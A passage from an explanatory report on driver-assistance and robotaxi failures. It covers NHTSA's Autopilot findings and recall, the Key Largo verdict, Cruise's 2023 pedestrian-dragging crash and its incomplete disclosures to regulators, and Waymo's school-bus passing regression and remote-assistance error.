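NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use freely. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping on their own. NHTSA also said that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas competitors mostly used words such as "assist".

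The steering design also caused crashes when a driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving at speed. NHTSA attributed 111 crashes to this kind of mode confusion, in which a person is mistaken about what the machine is doing. In 43 of the 55 it examined in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. The other 145 crashes involved a loss of control on wet or otherwise slippery roads, where Tesla advised against using the system.

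NHTSA could not establish how often cars crash with Autopilot on. Tesla's automatic reports mostly covered crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Tesla received no report of some crashes because the car had no mobile signal or the impact damaged its antenna. The agency therefore based its defect finding on what happened in the crashes. It concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

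Foreseeable misuse is use that violates the instructions in a way the developer could have predicted. Without this concept, a company can blame almost any crash of a supervised system on the person supervising it.

### The recall of two million cars

On 12 December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. In its filing, Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that strengthened the warnings to drivers. A passage quoted by Teslarati, a Tesla news site, also describes measures for use outside controlled-access highways and near traffic controls, and eventual suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

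On the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened a new query into whether the remedy worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Letting inattentive drivers decline a safeguard against inattention makes it much less effective. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates that appeared to address the same concerns without including them in the recall.

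Twenty crashes in just over four months show that the update did not eliminate the problem. NHTSA gave no mileage figures, so it is unclear whether the update reduced the crash rate. Tesla also still let drivers use Autosteer on roads it had not designed the system for.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

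*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the evidence before trial. McGee had Autopilot on, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, he received a message that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

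The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert that did not include a reason. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed over whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

In his testimony for the lawsuit, McGee acknowledged that he was responsible for driving and knew the car would not stop for signs, but he believed that on Autopilot it would stop for a parked car. In three months of ownership he had received 23 strikeouts, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all of this, but the company did not significantly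 restrict his use of Autopilot.

### The trial and the appeal

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla after settling separately with McGee. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury hear their claims of defective design and failure to warn. She also allowed them to seek punitive damages, writing that a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life for the sake of developing their product", as Fortune (2025) reported.

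The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because:

- Autosteer worked on Card Sound Road, although the owner's manual restricted it to highways and limited-access roads.
- The monitoring system did not make McGee pay enough attention.
- The car did not brake for the Tahoe.

On the claim of failure to warn, they argued that Tesla had not adequately explained the dangers of relying on Autopilot.

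In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's total was about $243 million.

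Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not chosen to use Autopilot or ignored any warning, and this mattered to the case. If McGee had sued, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Drivers, or people acting on their behalf, had filed lawsuits over earlier fatal Autopilot crashes, but the drivers' own inattention weakened their claims.

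Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In October 2025, while that request was pending, she sanctioned the company for violations she found "willful". Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside expert retrieved them, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The dispute shows how much outsiders depend on a developer for the records they need to understand a failure.

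Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that also backs Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages it owes, which would be about $128 million. It also cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, on what Tesla considers essentially the same evidence.

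### Tesla's defence

In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) called McGee the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding, he had overridden the cruise control, and he was looking for a phone instead of watching the road. Tesla had told him to supervise the car, both in the manual and on the screen each time he turned Autosteer on. The company also said tests showed that none of the most advanced cars of 2019 could have avoided a crash at his speed.

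The plaintiffs' experts made concessions that help Tesla. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, acknowledged that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. The other expert, Alan Moore, conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Other drivers run that stop sign without Autopilot.

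Tesla also argues more broadly that almost any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many careful ones. If juries punish companies for the actions of those few, the company says, carmakers will leave such features out and more people will die. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that the proposed alternatives have drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane is more prone to phantom braking.

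This argument has force if Autopilot saves lives overall, but Tesla's published statistics do not show that it does. Its crash rates for Autopilot typically count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and they have the reporting gaps that NHTSA identified. Tesla has made similar claims for Full Self-Driving, its more capable driver-assistance system, including that a car using it is "10x safer" than one driven by a human. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators drew on a Reuters investigation to criticise the comparison. Tesla had compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which includes many milder ones. It had also compared its cars with a much older national fleet, and left out crashes in which the system had switched off more than five seconds before impact,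 while federal reporting rules use a 30-second cutoff.

All of these choices make the system look safer, though a corrected comparison might still show that it is safer than an average driver. Even a proven benefit would not settle whether the developer had done enough, since a system can save lives on average and still lack a cheap safeguard that would have saved more.

### Whether Tesla could have prevented the misuse

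Tesla had good reason to expect drivers to misuse Autopilot. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems limit them to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla, and Tesla did not respond. The danger was foreseeable even though, as Tesla points out, NHTSA later declined to adopt the recommendations.

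Tesla's marketing made overconfidence more likely. A commercial released before McGee bought his car said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety", although he expected Tesla to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard the prediction, so they are weak evidence of what caused this crash, but they are better evidence that Tesla was encouraging the trust its manual warned against. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. Even that small share would be a large number of people across two million cars.

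Whether Tesla could have prevented the misuse through design depends on the safeguard. Its defence is strongest on braking for the Tahoe, because it could point to tests of rival cars and more sensitive braking would have caused more false alarms. Its defence is weaker on allowing Autosteer on this road, because the car already imposed a lower speed limit on similar roads. The software could therefore distinguish them from highways, and Tesla could have used the same information to keep Autosteer off.

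A longer suspension after a strikeout would have been even simpler, since it needed no camera or new sensor. Tesla only had to stop drivers from clearing the penalty by moving the gear selector. Cummings testified that the suspensions introduced by the 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot that day. Tesla calls this speculation, and nobody can know whether he would have looked down for the phone if he had been steering himself. But his 23 strikeouts in three months were a clear sign that the existing penalty was not changing his behaviour, and Tesla had the records.

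### Full Self-Driving and the Cybercab

Full Self-Driving also handles city streets, traffic lights and turns, but it requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA has been investigating it since October 2024 for crashes in fog, glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. The software is supposed to detect when its cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected defect is that it fails to do so. This failure is especially dangerous when drivers have become complacent, because they need more warning than attentive drivers do.

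NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which Electrek describes as one step from a forced recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* (Marquette, 2026) reported nine incidents, with one death and two injuries.

In a separate investigation into traffic violations, NHTSA asked Tesla in December 2025 for data to assess how well Full Self-Driving detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable. The investigation was still active in March 2026, when CBT News described it as covering cars that ran red lights.

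People have continued to die in crashes involving these systems, though the cause is often unclear. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot before crashing into a house and killing a 76-year-old woman (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes from federal filings that listed Autopilot or FSD as on. The filings do not establish that either system caused the crashes, and redactions make it harder for the public to find out.

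Tesla's Cybercab has no driver to serve as backup. The two-seat taxi has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The company can't blame a passenger for failing to supervise when a Cybercab makes a mistake, so the software must handle situations that Tesla has so far left to its customers.

NHTSA opened a query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and Tesla had done so for the Cybercab. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks what process and technical data Tesla relied on, and how far its certification depended on deciding that some standards did not apply to a car without manual controls.

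## Cruise's robotaxi after a collision, 2023

The software in a driverless car also has to control what the car does after a crash. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had run driverless taxis in San Francisco for two years when one hit a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, stopped, and then started moving again with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with much of Exponent's redacted. Neither firm assessed Cruise's general safety practices. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) merged the two reports' timelines and drew the engineering lessons that the firms had left out.

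### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when the light turned green. On the far side of the intersection, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

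| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | about 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | about 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | about 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
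| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| +1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| +1.83 | rises to 7.7 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| +8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The robotaxi had tracked the woman for half a minute before the Nissan hit her. It sped up by about 8 mph while she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react if anything changed. Koopman argues that speeding up potentially broke California's rule that drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk must slow down. The rule also lets drivers protect the pedestrian in other ways, so a breach isn't certain.

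About 4.8 seconds before its own impact, the robotaxi predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding in the next lane. The planning software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, but not whether the woman and the Nissan might hit each other.

Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi began to lose track of the woman. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her, and it braked because it detected something unidentified in the road ahead. Uber's software had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and Cruise's had a similar weakness. As Koopman points out, a person who has just been hit a few feet away is probably still close by, even if the sensors have lost her.

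### Whether it could have stopped in time

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the woman if it had called for the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact. That was the moment she landed in its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. The braking this would have required can be worked out from Exponent's figures, though the following calculation is not Exponent's own. At 18.4 mph, or 8.23 metres per second, stopping within 6.55 metres needs a steady deceleration of

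*a* = *v*² / 2*d* = 8.23² / (2 × 6.55) ≈ 5.2 m/s², or about 0.53 g

This leaves out the delay before the brakes respond. With an assumed delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have covered 1.6 metres before slowing and then needed to brake at about 0.7 g, roughly the limit Uber had set for its test cars. An ordinary car can brake that hard on a dry road.

The calculation also leaves out the time the robotaxi would need to recognise that a person had landed in its lane. The robotaxi had a better chance of avoiding the woman if it reacted when the Nissan hit her, more than two seconds earlier. According to Exponent's summary, it might still have hit her even if it had reacted to that first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation, unless the robotaxi needed more than two seconds to react.

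Most human drivers probably could not have stopped in time. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. But fast reactions are one of the industry's main arguments for automated cars, so a human driver's limits are a weak defence for a robotaxi. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps switching standards, treating the car as highly capable at predicting that a lane will be clear but no better than a person at braking.

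### Why the car moved again

After the impact, Cruise's software tried to work out which side of the car had been struck, using the latest tracked position of the object it had hit. The car's body blocked the lidar sensors' view of the area just in front of the bumper, leaving only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

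A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote assistance staff in Arizona had connected to it.

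Cruise had designed this pullover manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue. Moving out of traffic makes sense when the main danger is a collision with another vehicle. But if somebody is under the car, moving is the most dangerous thing it can do, and the software had no reliable way to check for that.

A side camera showed the feet and lower legs of the woman under the car the whole time, and the software briefly detected them without identifying or tracking them. One wheel also spun against her leg. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's systems interpreted the mismatch in wheel speeds as a failed sensor, which made the car stop after 20 feet. Cruise had programmed its cars to continue for up to 100 feet in search of a safe place to stop, so the wrong diagnosis kept the car from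 dragging her farther.

Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote assistance after a collision and stay still until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. However, stranded Cruise cars had already blocked streets and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents influenced the design. Uber had made a similar trade-off when it delayed braking to avoid false alarms. But Cruise could have used different rules for collisions and lost data connections. Its collision software treated every struck object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, and possibly having hit a person is a much stronger reason to stay still than losing a data connection.

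### A car with nothing broken

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Technicians had recalibrated one of the car's cameras that day, and it had passed its tests. The dragging was therefore a functional insufficiency, like the crash in Tempe. An inspection for broken parts would have cleared the car to carry passengers the next morning, even though the car would have dragged someone again in the same circumstances.

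That morning, Cruise's staff prepared an answer for NHTSA that included the sentence "We have not identified a fault in AV response". This was close to true if "fault" means a malfunction, but it did not address whether the response was safe. The mislabelled map was a partial exception, since it was an ordinary data error that could count as a malfunction. A correct label might have kept the car still that night, but the same design could still have dragged someone it had hit in another lane.

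On 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". It was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so another was unlikely on any given day. But the company already knew that its cars could drive off with an injured person underneath, and it kept them on the road for three more weeks.

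In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It told NHTSA that with the new version the robotaxi "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Cruise could therefore correct the dangerous response within about a month once it looked for it.

### The "insane hypothetical"

On 3 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the robotaxis, asked Cruise whether the car should have anticipated the danger. Afterwards Prashanthi Raman, who ran global government affairs at Cruise, complained to a colleague that the regulators "tend to ask insane hypotheticals". Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, agreed and thought it unrealistic to expect a car to predict a hit-and-run and brake for it. Koopman attributes the phrase "insane hypotheticals" to Cruise's staff in general, but in the messages Luu transcribes it came from a lawyer and a government-affairs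 executive rather than engineers.

Few people would think to test a car against this exact sequence, in which a pedestrian crosses its lane, stops in the next one, gets hit there and lands back in front of it. But Koopman argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not replace a methodical search for hazards, and that calling an event unforeseeable will not prevent the next one. The woman could also have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the robotaxi's lane, which would have created much the same danger without a collision throwing her there. A car that slowed for a pedestrian stranded in traffic would have been better prepared for both situations.

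The objection is even weaker for the dragging. A pedestrian can end up under a car after any frontal collision, so a hazard analysis of the pullover could have started with the question of what the car would do with a person underneath it, even if nobody had foreseen the Nissan.

Cruise also had an earlier warning about relying on predictions. In March 2023 one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise reported that the software had recognised the bus as articulated but reacted to the predicted path of the front section, which the car could not see, instead of to the rear section directly ahead. Cummings instead blamed an assumption about the bus's length. In October the collision software relied on a track that did not match the woman's actual position. The two errors occurred in different parts of the system and had different causes, so a repair for articulated buses would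 not have prevented the dragging. But after the bus collision, Cruise had reason to search for other places where a wrong estimate of an object's position could lead to a dangerous manoeuvre.

### What Cruise told regulators and the press

The remote assistance contractors were in the best position to know what had happened. According to notes from a later internal interview, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the car's hood. The notes also read, "You could see and hear the bumps". Cruise did not interview the contractors until 10 October, and Quinn Emanuel could not confirm their accounts. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander.

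At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. His finding came up at a 6 a.m. meeting about the crash, which more than 100 employees attended. The press team still kept telling reporters that day that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. Cruise's executives were preoccupied with correcting early reports that had blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan. They decided not to correct the company's statement, partly to avoid another round of news coverage.

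Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that morning. In each meeting, by the company's account, Wood tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but his home internet connection kept interrupting it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although Fenrick had called it the "biggest issue" while preparing for NHTSA. Cruise had planned to play the video without comment and wait for questions. In the afternoon, the city's transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruptions and immediately asked about the car's second movement.

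Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but the DMV did not get a copy until 13 October, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, did not get one until 19 October. DMV officials maintain that Cruise never showed them the dragging on 3 October and that they learned of it from another agency.

The written reports were also incomplete. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left most of the reporting to a paralegal, and its first two reports omitted the dragging. The third included it, after General Motors had urged Cruise to be thorough.

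Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging from everyone. But in the exchange about hypotheticals, one of the two colleagues wrote that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". At that point Cruise knew that regulators had misunderstood and chose not to correct them. The law firm was also working for Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators.

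Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, is harsher about the company's dealings with the press, where he thinks the deception became intentional at some point. He also warns that the summary "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" leaves out the human driver who hit her first and fled.

### Suspension, penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 for two reasons. It doubted that the cars could respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and it found that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging had hindered its oversight. Koopman suggests that this failure, more than the crash itself, forced the company to stop operating, but prompt disclosure would have removed only the second reason for the suspension.

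Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere. Vogt resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies investigating Cruise, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

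The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for leaving details of the crash out of its reports, according to KSFO. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. Claims Journal (2024) described a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put off prosecuting a company while it keeps to agreed terms.

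Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise accepted responsibility. A company may admit to a charge to avoid a trial, but Cruise's admission still carries more weight than Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding about intent, which was explicitly provisional.

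Cruise had resumed testing in Arizona by December 2024, but its taxi service never recovered. That month, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved Cruise's technical work into driver-assistance systems. General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the crash and its aftermath may have been only part of the reason.

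## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

An update to software already in use can break something that worked before, which engineers call a regression. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a regression in the autumn of 2025, when its driverless cars began passing school buses that were picking up or dropping off children.

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and the stop sign on its side is extended, because children may be crossing where drivers can't see them. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly, mostly in Austin, Texas. They hit nobody, so Waymo had a chance to learn from the failure before it hurt anyone.

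### How an update made stopped cars drive on

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files to describe a recall. The defect arose from an old feature that kept Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and a new change in how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The change came with a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September.

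At a school bus, the two features combined as follows:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a bus with its signals on.
2. Using the new prediction method, the software concluded that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The old feature ranked getting out of the way above staying still.
4. The car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

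A person would see at once that the second step is a mistake. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a loading bus won't move until it has closed its door and switched off its signals.

The ranking in the third step was older than the update. By Waymo's account, it had caused no such behaviour before August, presumably because the earlier predictions seldom or never triggered it at a school bus. The danger came only from combining the ranking with the new predictions, which may well have been more accurate on average. Engineers could have tested the ranking with the old predictions and found nothing wrong.

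Combinations of features are hard to check because a system with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 features. But Waymo knew which part it had changed, so it could have listed the features that act on predictions and checked what each would do if the predictions shifted. School buses were a promising case to check because two of the software's goals conflict there. Other vehicles shouldn't block a bus, but they must also obey its signals, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) classes as traffic control devices. The recall report does not describe the tests that the August release passed, so it is unclear whether Waymo tested this combination.

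A regression also weakens the evidence from earlier driving. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but Koopman notes that most of those miles were on other versions of the software.

### From the first known event to the recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo detected this through its fleet monitoring and later identified it as the first known event caused by the defect.

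On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down the other side, close to students who were getting off. A television station aired video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and concluded that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

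In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out, and found the defect. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. After the fix, the software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. The release also included other, unspecified improvements to how the cars behaved around school buses.

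The recall Waymo filed on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall's main effect was to put the defect and its cause on the public record. Waymo took longer to do that than to write the fix. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it planned to file a recall. Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to file one.

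The first repaired car was on the road 44 days after the first known event, which is fairly quick for a fault engineers had to trace through two interacting features. Koopman argues that Waymo reacted only when public pressure began. Waymo says it was investigating a rising rate of events. The Atlanta video came out before that investigation, so the dates fit either account.

### Violations after the fix

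Austin's school district was unusually well placed to check the fix because in 2024 it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who passed illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November 2025, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

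The district complained that five violations had happened after 5 November, when Waymo told it that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. An incident on 1 December is much stronger evidence, because every car had the new software by then. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* said the car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

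In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after the test. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 in total.

The recall report describes cars that slow or stop and then set off too early, but some cars behaved in other ways. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* describes recordings of cars that kept accelerating past buses while students got on and off. In a December video described in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025), the car stopped only briefly, after committing the violation.

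Koopman concludes that Waymo's explanation "simply does not match up with the videos". The explanation may still be correct for the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the defect, all from before the fix was complete, but fail to account for the whole problem. The fix changed which goal takes priority when a school bus has active signals, so it could not help a car that failed to recognise those signals. Waymo seems to have considered that possibility. In a statement Koopman quotes, it said it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions", which would help the software recognise a bus's signals but has little to do with how the software ranks its goals.

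If a car can pass a loading bus for several independent reasons, each of them rare, the overall rate is roughly the sum of their separate rates. Fixing one cause leaves the others in place, so a developer that then tests only the situation it has repaired could see a perfect result and wrongly conclude that the cars now stop for school buses.

It is also unclear whether Waymo corrected the predictions themselves. The recall report describes a change to the ranking but does not mention any change to the prediction method. If the software still misjudges when a car is in the way, the error could cause problems in situations without school buses.

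### Wrong advice from remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

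The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, as the law required, a fourth human driver illegally passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same.

After Cruise's crash, Koopman recommended that a robotaxi wait for remote assistance before moving. Waymo's car did wait, though in a different kind of situation, but waiting helps only if the advice is right. The NTSB has not explained the remote agent's answer. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus or too little time. The question also asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the agent would have answered "No" if either seemed false.

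The software could also have been designed so that one wrong answer was not enough to move the car. How far it should trust a "No" depends on what its own sensors have detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors make it 90 percent likely that the signals are on, and that agents answer wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

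A car that always followed the agent's answer in this situation would pass a loading bus about one time in six, even though the agent is right 98 percent of the time. Waiting longer usually delays the trip by a minute or two, while driving on could kill a child, so a careful design would keep the car stopped or ask a second agent. The NTSB has not published how certain Waymo's software was or how much weight it gave the agent's answer.

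Uber's operator and Tesla's drivers had to notice danger after long uneventful periods, whereas a remote agent must judge a scene that has only just appeared on a screen. Developers can measure how often agents misjudge scenes by giving them recorded ones with known answers. The error rate is harder to measure in ordinary operation. In a filing to California's regulator about its cars' stoppages during a power outage, Waymo acknowledged that without an expert's review of each stop, it cannot always be certain that remote assistance was needed.

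The risk was foreseeable before the Oltorf Street incident. Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo, in an information request, to explain what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses and what criteria the software or an agent used to decide whether a car could proceed.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). It later added an incident from 25 March, in which a Waymo car passed a bus while children were boarding, as reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

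### NHTSA's recall query

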